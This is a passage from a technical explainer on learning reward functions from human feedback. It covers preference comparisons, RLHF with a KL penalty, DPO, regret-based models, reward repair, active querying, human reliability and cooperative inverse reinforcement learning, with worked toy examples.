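Three processes run at the same time:

1. The agent acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the rewards that the model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person. She says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that she can't compare them.
3. The program adjusts the reward model to fit all her answers so far, leaving out the pairs she couldn't compare.

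To fit the model, the program needs to know how likely each answer is under a given reward function. Write $\hat r(\tau)$ for the sum of the model's rewards along a clip $\tau$. The probability that she prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ is then

$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \sigma\big(\hat r(\tau_1) - \hat r(\tau_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and $\beta = 1$. Statisticians call it the Bradley-Terry model, after a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. Chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

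The program looks for the reward function that makes her answers most likely, which means minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\tau_1,\tau_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu \log P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) + (1-\mu)\log P(\tau_2 \succ \tau_1)\Big]$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if she preferred $\tau_1$, 0 if she preferred $\tau_2$ and ½ if she found them equally good.

Suppose the robot's reward model already has the right values for reaching the goal and for each step, and only has to learn the penalty $c$ for a rug cell. Route B then returns $2c - 2$ more than route A. If the owner compares the two routes 100 times and chooses route B 88 times, the average loss per answer is:

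| Rug penalty | Predicted probability that she chooses B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.89 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

The loss is lowest at the true penalty of 2. If she had chosen route B every time, instead of choosing route A 12 times, the loss would have kept falling as the penalty grew. Christiano and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that discourages large values in the network. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when the right answer is obvious.

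The reward model gives a reward to every step, but the comparisons don't identify which step made a clip better. The model has to learn this from many clips that contain different steps.

### Simulated robots, Atari games and a backflip

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks that already had a reward function, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and compared clips of one to two seconds, taking three to five seconds per answer. The researchers also ran the method with simulated answers that always favoured the clip with the higher true reward.

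On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 human comparisons were usually only slightly less effective than the same number of simulated ones, which nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 simulated comparisons, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward guided the agent better because it also gave credit for behaviour that usually comes before success. On a task with a four-legged robot, human comparisons did much better than simulated ones. The contractors who made them had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

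The seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human comparisons for each. With simulated answers, agents came close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong, and did so more slowly on Seaquest and Q\*bert. They improved on Space Invaders and Breakout but never reached that level. Human answers usually worked about as well as simulated ones or slightly worse. On Q\*bert, agents trained on human answers never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained on human answers beat an agent trained on the real score with a similar algorithm. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes another car, so it rarely scores, but the contractors tended to favour any progress towards overtaking.

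The results with human answers come from a single run per task, and one of the researchers gave the answers for two of the robot tasks. The researchers also changed the tasks so that episodes no longer ended when the robot fell over or the player died, because such an ending would itself give the agent information about the goal.

The method is most useful for tasks that have no reward function, such as a backflip, where it isn't clear how anyone would write one. The researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, land upright and repeat, using about 900 comparisons that took less than an hour. They also used 800 comparisons to teach a two-legged runner to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 to teach an Enduro car to keep level with other cars. They made these comparisons themselves and judged success by watching the result, since there was no score to check.

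The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. When they collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents did poorly. On Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept up endless rallies that repeated the same movements. The early clips showed only what an untrained agent does, so the reward model learned only part of the true reward. As the policy changes, people need to judge the new behaviour too.

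Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame. On the robot tasks, fitting the model to comparisons worked much better than fitting it to exact numerical scores, even though a program with access to the true reward supplied both. Rewards on those tasks vary widely in size, which makes scores hard to predict.

At 2017 prices, human time already cost about as much as computing. Training on an Atari game took about \$25 of computer time, and 5,000 comparisons took a person about five hours, which would cost \$36 at the US minimum wage.

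### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers of language models adapted this loop to start from a model that can already write. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then have it write two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better answer in each pair. To make the reward model, developers add a layer that outputs a single number to a copy of this model, then fit it with the same cross-entropy loss. Finally, they train the language model to write answers that score well.

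In this last stage, they also penalise the model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model as it was before the stage began. For a prompt $x$, the aim is

$$\max_\pi \;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\hat r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \eta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The sum is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the trained policy favours answers that the reference policy rarely gives. $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Most papers write it as $\beta$, but it is unrelated to how reliably people choose.

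The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to those that people compared, because a reward model is accurate mainly for answers like these. It also stops the policy from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

The policy that best meets this aim has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\hat r(x,y)/\eta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation is the same as for the Boltzmann formula, with closeness to the reference policy in place of entropy.

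The formula also works for a robot that chooses between whole routes. Suppose the reference policy takes each route half the time, which gives a true return of 3. The table shows the true return after training with a reward model that learned the rug penalty and with one that missed it.

| Strength of the penalty, $\eta$ | Reward model includes the rug | Reward model misses the rug |
|---|---|---|
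| 10 | 3.10 | 2.90 |
| 1 | 3.76 | 2.24 |
| 0.1 | 4.00 | 2.00 |

A strong penalty limits the benefit from a good reward model as much as it limits the damage from a bad one. The developer has to set $\eta$ without knowing which kind of reward model they have.

### Skipping the reward model

The procedure for language models is complicated because developers have to train several models, and the language model has to generate new answers throughout the final stage. Rafailov and colleagues showed that developers can instead train the policy directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

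Their derivation starts from the formula for the best policy and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \eta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \eta \log Z(x)$$

Every reward function can therefore be written in terms of its optimal policy. That expression includes $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which takes too much computation to evaluate. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels out because it depends only on the prompt. This cancellation makes a separate reward model unnecessary.

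What remains is a loss that contains only the two policies. If $y_w$ is the answer the person preferred and $y_l$ is the other one, then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\eta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \eta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

This is the earlier loss with $\eta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ in place of the reward. Suppose again that the reference policy in the room takes each route half the time, $\eta$ is 1, and the owner chooses route B in 88% of comparisons. The loss is then lowest for a policy that takes route B 88% of the time. Fitting a reward model and then training a policy on it with the same penalty gives the same policy, which has the return of 3.76 in the table.

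Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. The change is larger for pairs that the current policy ranks in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

In experiments with language models of up to 6 billion parameters, small by current standards, DPO controlled the sentiment of a text better than the usual procedure and did as well or better at summarising and at answering single questions. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the method as much simpler to implement and more stable in training.

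In theory, the two routes lead to the same policy if there are enough comparisons, the search is perfect and people choose as the Bradley-Terry model predicts. In practice, they train on different data. A separate reward model can score new answers as the policy changes, while DPO in its basic form learns only from a fixed set of pairs. Rafailov and colleagues present the fixed set as an advantage because developers can reuse public datasets. However, the Pong agents that trained on a fixed set of early comparisons did badly, even though they had a reward model. With either method, developers can address this by collecting comparisons of the new policy's behaviour and training again.

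### What people mean when they prefer a clip

The loss assumes that a person compares two clips by adding up the rewards in each. This is reasonable for whole trips across the room, but less so for clips of a second or two, which end before the trip does.

Suppose the robot is four steps from its goal with only bare floor ahead. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Each step has a reward of −1, so both clips total −2, and the model predicts that the owner is equally likely to choose either, although most people would choose the first.

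Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge clips by regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best the agent could have done. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return that the agent can get from state $s$ onwards. If nothing in the environment depends on chance, the regret of a clip that starts in $s_0$ and ends in $s_k$ is

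$$\text{regret}(\tau) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_k)\Big)$$

| Clip | Total reward | Best return from its start | Best return from its end | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Two steps away from it | −2 | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The probability of preferring a clip then depends on the difference in regret rather than in total reward. In this example, that probability is 0.98 for the clip that ends nearer the goal.

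Knox and colleagues also describe two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds towards the wall, but the clip ends before the crash, so it contains no penalty. In the other, the car swerves out of an almost certain crash and scrapes the wall, which incurs a small penalty. The first clip has the higher total reward, but the second has the lower regret.

If the environment involves chance, regret compares the agent's actions with the best available ones and ignores luck, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even in a clip where the ticket wins. A clip's regret is then the negative sum of its actions' advantages, measured against the best policy. COACH similarly treats praise as an advantage, but measures it against the agent's current policy.

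The researchers tested which model describes people better by having online workers judge clips of a delivery van on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned \$50, hitting a sheep lost \$50, and each move cost \$1 or \$2 depending on the road surface. Coins and roadblocks slightly changed the total. The workers learned these values and drove the van themselves before comparing 40 to 50 pairs of clips. Excluding people who had misunderstood the task left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

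They measured how well each model predicted these preferences by the average cross-entropy loss, where lower is better:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability given to the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Total reward | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Regret | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The last column converts each loss back into a probability (a geometric mean). Regret predicted people's choices better, but neither model predicted them well. Regret's advantage came only partly from the rewards inside the clips. Among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people still tended to prefer the clip that improved the van's position more (rank correlation of about 0.3).

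The researchers also learned reward functions from these preferences and trained policies on them. With about 180 preferences or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With fewer, the regret model did so more often than the total-reward model. The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the total-reward model, and without those pairs its policies did worse than driving at random.

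The regret model assumes that people can recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful when the task is hard for them. Calculating the regret of a clip also takes a lot of computation, because the program needs the best possible return under each reward function it considers, so it has to solve the task again and again. Knox and colleagues used an approximation on their small grid. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that regret took too much computation for simulations of traffic and insulin treatment. They also cite two groups, led by Park and by Kim, that argued in 2026 that regret measured against the agent's actual policy may fit people's judgements better.

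The choice of model makes no difference when chance plays no part and both behaviours start in the same state and run until the task ends, because the difference in regret then equals the difference in total reward. The owner's choice between route A and route B meets these conditions, as does a choice between two complete answers to the same prompt if the conversation stops there. The choice of model can matter when comparing two replies in the middle of a longer conversation, where one reply may be better because of what it leads to.

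### Repairing a written reward

Christiano and colleagues' method starts with no reward function at all. But an engineer who has written a reward that omits the rug has still got the goal and the cost of each step right, and would have to collect comparisons to teach these again. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method for correcting a written reward, called Preference-Based Reward Repair, adds a learned correction $g$ to the original reward $\tilde r$:

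$$\hat r(s,a,s') = \tilde r(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s')$$

The correction is a neural network. To train it, the program sorts the comparisons into a set $D^+$, in which the written reward already ranks the two trajectories as the person does, and a set $D^-$, in which it doesn't. If $g(\tau)$ is the total correction along a trajectory, $\tau_w$ is the preferred trajectory and $\tau_l$ is the other, the loss is

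$$\mathcal{L}(g) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(\tilde r + g) + \frac{\lambda_1}{|D^+|}\sum_{D^+}\big[g(\tau_w)^2 + g(\tau_l)^2\big] + \frac{\lambda_2}{|D^-|}\sum_{D^-} g(\tau_w)^2$$

The first term is the usual preference loss. The term with $\lambda_1$ discourages corrections where the written reward was already right. The term with $\lambda_2$ discourages corrections to the preferred trajectory when the written reward was wrong, so the program mostly lowers the reward of the other trajectory. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows, so the preferences can override these assumptions.

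In the room, the program could fit the owner's preference for route B by raising route B's reward or by lowering route A's. The last term makes it lower route A's reward, which is the one that is wrong.

To expose the errors, the program asks in each round for preferences between the newly trained policy's trajectories and those of a reference policy. The reference policy only provides trajectories for comparison, so it doesn't have to be very good. Unlike the reference policy used in training language models, it doesn't constrain the agent.

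The researchers tested the method in four environments known for reward hacking, which Pan and colleagues and Laidlaw and colleagues had also used:

| Environment | Reference policy | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic restrictions | Imitates real governments' strategies | 6,241 |
| Insulin treatment | Imitates a few demonstrations by a simple controller | 1,521 |
| Traffic | Imitates a few demonstrations by a model of human driving | 361 |
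| Watering tomatoes | Trained to water only some of the tomatoes | 361 |

After two rounds, repaired rewards produced much better policies than every alternative in three of the environments. In the fourth, traffic, repair only matched learning a reward from scratch. By the end, repair did at least as well as the alternatives in all four environments, and its policies outperformed the reference policy in each. The researchers repeated the main comparison with nine runs per method. In every environment except traffic, repair was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round, and no alternative was significantly better once the comparisons had begun.

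One alternative was to keep the written reward and penalise the agent for leaving the reference policy. This did worse than repairing the reward, even though the researchers used the true reward to choose the best form of the penalty. Staying close to the reference policies was not enough because those policies were too poor.

The tomato task shows how learning from scratch can fail. The robot should water each tomato once, and in the comparisons, trajectories that visited more tomatoes always won. After 1,800 comparisons, the reward model had learned to reward the robot whenever it entered a square with a tomato, so the robot stayed on one such square. When the researchers used the usual preference loss to learn the correction, the loss raised the reward for whatever the reference policy did. The robot copied that policy and left the other tomatoes dry.

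Repair works only if the written reward contains some information about the aim. When the researchers started from a randomly initialised neural network in the tomato task, the method didn't recover good behaviour. A repaired reward can also fail if a new policy is trained on it for much longer than during the repair, which eventually made the treatment worse in the insulin task.

The method can also stop too early. Suppose the reference policy always stays put and the written reward omits the rug. The robot takes route A, and the owner prefers this to a robot that never moves, since the true returns are 2 and 0. The written reward ranks the two in the same order, so the program corrects nothing and the robot keeps driving over the rug. The proof by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarantees only that, under strong assumptions, once the policy stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference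 policy. A reference policy that sometimes goes round the rug would expose the error. An untrained, random policy tries many different things, which may be why it worked about as well in their tests as the more sensible ones.

A program, rather than people, generated every preference in these experiments from the true reward, using the Bradley-Terry model. The researchers say that collecting so many preferences from experts would have cost too much. In most of the environments, the program compared whole trajectories, partly because it is unclear what people mean when they judge short clips. But a whole trajectory in the pandemic task covers 192 decisions about restrictions. At one minute per comparison, a single round would take a person 104 hours, and their answers probably would not follow the true reward as closely as the program's did.

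## How much an answer tells the agent

Each comparison takes a person's time, so an agent should ask for the ones from which it expects to learn the most about what the person wants. Information theory measures the amount learned in bits. A reliable answer to a yes-or-no question conveys one bit if both answers were equally likely.

Write $b$ for the robot's belief, meaning the probabilities it gives to the possible reward functions. Its uncertainty is the entropy of those probabilities, $H(b)$, as in the derivation of the Boltzmann model but with logarithms to base 2, so that the unit is bits. The expected information gain of a question is the average amount by which the answer reduces the uncertainty:

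$$I = H(b) - \sum_c P(c)\,H(b \mid c)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the robot gives to answer $c$, and $H(b \mid c)$ is the uncertainty that remains after hearing it.

Suppose a robot assigns equal probability to rug penalties of 0 and 2, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, and asks the owner to compare routes A and B. If $\beta$ is 1, then whichever route she picks, the robot's probability for one of the penalties rises to 0.88. That leaves 0.53 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.47 bits. The table gives the expected information gain about the rug penalty for other questions and values of $\beta$.

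| Question | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A or route B? | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Route A or staying put? | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Route B or staying put? | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot learns nothing about the rug by asking its owner to compare route B with staying put, because route B never touches the rug and returns 4 under either penalty. It learns little more by asking her to compare route A with staying put, because the trip is worth making under either penalty. Her answer to that question is informative only because she makes mistakes more often if the penalty is 2, so the robot learns less from a more reliable owner. The choice of question therefore matters at least as much as how carefully she answers.

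The agent also learns less from repeating a question. After one answer about routes A and B at $\beta = 1$, asking again has an expected information gain of 0.21 bits.

Bits don't measure how useful the information is. A robot that is unsure whether the penalty is 2 or 5 has 1 bit to learn, but it should take route B in either case.

### Letting the robot choose its questions

In active querying, the agent chooses its own questions, usually picking the one with the highest expected information gain. Jeon and colleagues point out that reward-rational choice already provides the probability of each answer under each reward function, which this calculation requires. The agent can compare types of feedback in the same way, subtracting a penalty for the person's time.

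Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, write the same gain in a form that shows what makes a good question:

$$I = H(\text{answer}) - \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[H(\text{answer} \mid r)\big]$$

The formula takes the robot's uncertainty about what the person will answer and subtracts how uncertain she would be, given what she wants. A good question is one that the person can answer easily but whose answer the robot can't predict.

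An earlier method, volume removal, scores a question only by how hard it is for the robot to predict the answer. In the room, comparing routes A and B gets the same score as comparing route B with itself, because the robot expects each answer half the time in both cases. Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question with identical options always gets the highest possible score under volume removal, even though its information gain is zero. The method can also produce questions that are merely very hard to answer, such as whether a car should merge at 24.9 or 25.1 miles per hour.

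In their simulations, choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four environments. They also asked each person 30 questions, half chosen by each method, in random order. Fifteen people judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a real robot arm. People found the information-gain questions significantly easier in every environment. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour learned from those questions.

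Bıyık and colleagues cite later work by Habibian and colleagues (2021), which found that questions chosen this way, though easy to answer, may lead people to think the robot hasn't understood something it has already learned.

The robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer can set a threshold in bits, and the robot stops once no question is expected to gain more than that. With a threshold of 0.3 bits, the robot in the room would ask about routes A and B once, when it expects to gain 0.47 bits, but not a second time, when it would expect only 0.21. To choose the threshold, the designer has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

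Finding the best sequence of questions takes too much computation in general, so these methods choose only the best next question each time.

### Demonstrations or comparisons

An answer to a question with two options carries at most 1 bit. A demonstration can carry more, because the person chooses from many routes. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether the rug penalty is 0 or 2, or whether reaching the goal is worth 10 or 0. That is 2 bits of uncertainty. The owner can demonstrate route A, route B or staying put.

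| Feedback | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of A and B | 0.007 | 0.47 | 1 |
| Comparison of A and staying put | 0.050 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Comparison of B and staying put | 0.044 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Demonstration | 0.046 | 1.16 | 1.5 |

A demonstration gives the agent more information than any comparison when the owner is reliable, but comparing route A with staying put is slightly more informative when the owner is very unreliable.

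Jeon and colleagues tested how demonstrations and comparisons perform as a robot learns. Their simulated robot had to recover three reward weights in grids of coloured cells. It could ask for demonstrations, comparisons or both, and it chose the request expected to rule out the most candidate rewards. They used four grids for the questions and four others to measure the robot's performance, and averaged the results over 50 true rewards with ten requests each. Demonstrations ruled out many rewards at the start but soon stopped helping, while comparisons were slower but eventually more precise. Using both gave lower regret than demonstrations alone, and took fewer requests to reach that level than comparisons alone.

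The room example suggests why further demonstrations stop being informative. An owner who makes no mistakes demonstrates route B if the rug penalty is above 1 and route A if it is below 1, so the robot learns nothing new from a second demonstration. A comparison can include routes she would never demonstrate, such as an eight-step detour that returns 2. She would prefer this detour to route A only if the penalty is above 2.

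Bıyık and colleagues measured how many comparisons a demonstration can replace. In their simulations, a robot learned the reward weights about as well from one demonstration followed by 10 comparisons as it did from 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task and 20 in a robot arm task. The simulated users gave good demonstrations, and the robot chose its comparisons by volume removal, so a better way of choosing them might have narrowed the gap. Starting with three demonstrations instead of one slowed learning in the robot arm task, where good demonstrations are harder to produce.

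Real people had more trouble when fifteen of them trained a real robot arm to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Each participant trained it once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. They significantly preferred the robot trained with both demonstrations and comparisons. Many had struggled to steer the arm, and some of the robots trained only on demonstrations avoided the obstacle so strongly that they never tried to reach the goal. Participants did not find the combined method easier, though, and several complained that the program took about 45 seconds to generate each comparison.

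Bıyık and colleagues also argue that demonstrations should come before questions. A demonstration conveys the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions if it already has one. Their proof holds for a single question, but for several it assumes that choosing the best next question each time also produces the best sequence, which isn't guaranteed. In their simulations, starting with the demonstration was consistently but only slightly better.

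### Misjudging how reliable people are

In Jeon and colleagues' experiment, every answer was free of errors. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, varied $\beta$ in simulated grids and found that demonstrations were the most informative type only when people were reliable. When people were unreliable (low $\beta$), comparisons were more informative, even if people were equally unreliable at both. An unreliable person giving a demonstration can do anything, and will mostly do something uninformative, while a comparison can limit her to two options that distinguish the rewards in question. The usual advice to begin with demonstrations therefore depends on how reliable the person is.

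Steering a robot is harder than choosing between two routes, so people do it less reliably, but programs often set $\beta$ to 1 for both. Suppose the owner's true $\beta$ is 0.5 when she steers and 2 when she compares. She fumbles the controls and sends the robot over the rug, then says that route B is better. A robot that uses these values of $\beta$ raises its belief in a rug penalty of 2 from 0.50 to 0.95. A robot that uses a $\beta$ of 1 for both gives the demonstration too much weight and the comparison too little, so its belief stays at 0.50.

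Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating $\beta$ does more harm than underestimating it. If the person never makes a mistake, the true reward is among those that best explain her feedback, whatever $\beta$ the robot assumes. If she does, the probability the robot assigns to her answer under the true reward falls exponentially as its assumed $\beta$ rises. For example, if the rug penalty is 2 and she picks route A by mistake, that probability is 0.27 at an assumed $\beta$ of 0.5, 0.12 at 1 and 0.02 at 2. A high $\beta$ makes the robot more confident in what it infers from each answer, so a single mistake can leave it confident in the wrong reward.

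Underestimating $\beta$ also hurts learning when the robot chooses the questions. In one simulation, the true $\beta$ was 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stopping the robot. The robot learned much better when it chose what to ask for using these values instead of a default of 1, because with the default it underestimated how good the comparisons were. When the defaults were all too high, using the correct values to interpret the answers mattered more than using them to choose the questions.

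A designer can estimate $\beta$ by telling people what reward to pursue, collecting their feedback and finding the value that makes that feedback most likely. Ghosal and colleagues used four such rewards and collected five pieces of feedback for each. The estimated values also helped when the simulated person had a systematic bias, such as caring too much about immediate rewards, instead of making random errors. They didn't help when the person was too optimistic about what would happen, and no value of $\beta$ described strongly optimistic behaviour well.

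The researchers then tried the method with seven people, using controls for demonstrations that they had made slippery. The estimated $\beta$ gave better results than the default, especially when the robot chose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made little difference for comparisons alone, since people answered those almost perfectly. A test with seven people and a deliberately awkward interface is weak evidence of how much estimating $\beta$ matters elsewhere. It is also unclear how well people can act on a reward assigned to them.

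### When the person is trying to teach

So far, the robot has chosen its questions and the owner has simply done what she preferred. If she knows it is learning from her, she can also choose what to show it.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, model this as a game between a person and a robot. At each step both see the state $s$, the person takes action $a_H$ and the robot takes action $a_R$. Both then receive the same reward,

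$$R(s, a_H, a_R; \theta)$$

where $\theta$ describes what the person wants. Only she knows $\theta$, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. The robot does better by learning what she wants, and she does better by helping it learn, although nobody has added a reward for teaching or learning.

This differs from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning in two ways. First, the robot doesn't adopt her reward as its own. If it learns that she wants coffee in the morning, it should bring her coffee, not want some itself. Second, she can take the robot into account when she acts. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone to make it, because the learner never sees where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot has been on the heat too long.

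Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which the best demonstration differs from the best performance. A person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth $\theta$ to the person and a staple is worth $1-\theta$, and the robot treats every value of $\theta$ between 0 and 1 as equally likely. The person goes first and can make two items. The robot watches, then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

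Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so she slightly prefers staples. If she ignores the robot, she makes two staples. A robot that expects her to ignore it concludes that $\theta$ is somewhere below 0.5 and makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, it concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each.

| What she makes | Value of her items | What the robot makes | Value of its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
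| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. For any $\theta$ below 0.5, making two staples leads to a total of $92(1-\theta)$, while making one of each always leads to 51. So she should make one of each when $\theta$ is above 41/92 (about 0.45) and, by symmetry, below 51/92 (about 0.55). Someone who ignored the robot would do so only if $\theta$ were exactly 0.5.

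The researchers also simulated a person steering a robot around a grid with several areas of high reward. A person who simply performs well goes straight to the best area and stays there, so the robot learns where that is and little else. The simulated teacher instead chose a trajectory $\tau$ by

$$\max_\tau \;\; \theta^\top \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ gives the trajectory's feature totals, and $\phi_\theta$ gives the totals the robot would expect on average from someone with reward weights $\theta$. $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher gives up to match $\phi_\theta$. In one example, the teacher visited both areas of high reward. Across 500 randomly drawn rewards, the robot learned significantly better from the teacher than from the person who just performed well.

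The robot did best when it assumed the person was fairly reliable but not perfect. If it assumes she is perfect, many reward functions predict the same route, so she can't show it which one she has.

The teacher in these simulations knew exactly how the robot learned, which real owners don't. The best pair of strategies also requires the person and robot to agree on them in advance, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call infeasible in practice. The pair is also hard to compute. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the computation by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. In its solutions to larger problems, the person teaches and the robot interprets her behaviour as teaching, which earns her more reward.

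In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2020), Woodward, Finn and Hausman trained an agent together with a partner agent that knew the task, and the pair learned to share information, seek it and answer questions. When the trained agent then worked with a human user, it learned from the interaction without a reward function or a set of demonstrations, and they did significantly better together than the person did alone.

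### Assuming teaching that isn't there

People change their behaviour when they are teaching. In an experiment from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho et al., 2016), 60 people moved around a grid with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible reward functions. One group only collected points. The other group knew that someone else would watch their route and use it to learn how to play on a different grid, and they received that person's points as a bonus. Milli and Dragan reanalysed the data in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) and report that the teachers more often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles. A robot that expected efficient routes would have no good explanation for the loops.

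A robot that expects to be taught can misread a person who isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan show this with a robot that doesn't know whether it may cross the grass. Suppose a path over the grass and a path on the pavement are equally good if grass is allowed. Someone who doesn't mind the grass and isn't thinking about the robot takes each path half the time, while a teacher would always take the grass to show that it is allowed. If the first person happens to take the pavement, a robot that expects a teacher will wrongly conclude that grass is forbidden.

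Now the robot sees someone walk on the pavement. If it began undecided and takes the walk literally, as someone going where she wants to go, its belief that grass is off limits rises from 0.50 to 0.67. If it assumes she is teaching, it becomes certain. A robot that takes a teacher literally learns less than it could. But a robot that wrongly assumes someone is teaching can become certain that grass is off limits when it isn't, because she happened to use the pavement.

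Milli and Dragan proved that the literal robot's mistake is never the worse of the two, in any game where person and robot share a payoff. Here a teacher is someone who adapts her behaviour to a literal robot. The proof ranks the four possible pairs from highest payoff to lowest, with ties allowed:

| Person | Robot | Why the pair does at least as well as the next one |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Expects teaching | This robot is the best response to a teacher |
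| Teaches | Literal | Teaching a literal robot works at least as well as ignoring it, or she wouldn't teach |
| Just acts | Literal | This robot is the best response to someone who just acts |
| Just acts | Expects teaching | – |

In the data from Ho and colleagues' experiment, the literal robot identified the true reward slightly more often than the robot that expected teaching, even with people who were teaching, though that difference wasn't significant. By this ranking, the robot that expected teaching should still have done best with those people. It did worst of all with people who were only collecting points.

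Part of the reason is that not everyone who is told to teach does so. The teaching model fit only 70% of that group better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected teaching dropped to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The robot that expected teaching was still more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the teaching model in ways that the mixture leaves out.

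Giving the robot a more accurate model of people did not fix the problem. Milli and Dragan proved that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse for inferring what someone wants. In their proof, one kind of behaviour occurs under only one of two possible rewards. A model can be wrong about how often that behaviour occurs, and so predict poorly, but still identify the reward whenever the behaviour appears.

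The result comes from one task and may not carry over to language. In the shape-collecting game, the program that considered what teachers had left unsaid did better than the literal one. People who write a message to a learner nearly always mean to inform it, but someone crossing a room may not mean to communicate anything.

Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of having them guess whether someone is teaching. A simple robot that takes behaviour literally may learn better if people can predict what it will conclude. The short guide that Martín-Urcelay and colleagues gave their commenters worked the same way, by telling them what the agent could use.

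## What feedback leaves undetermined

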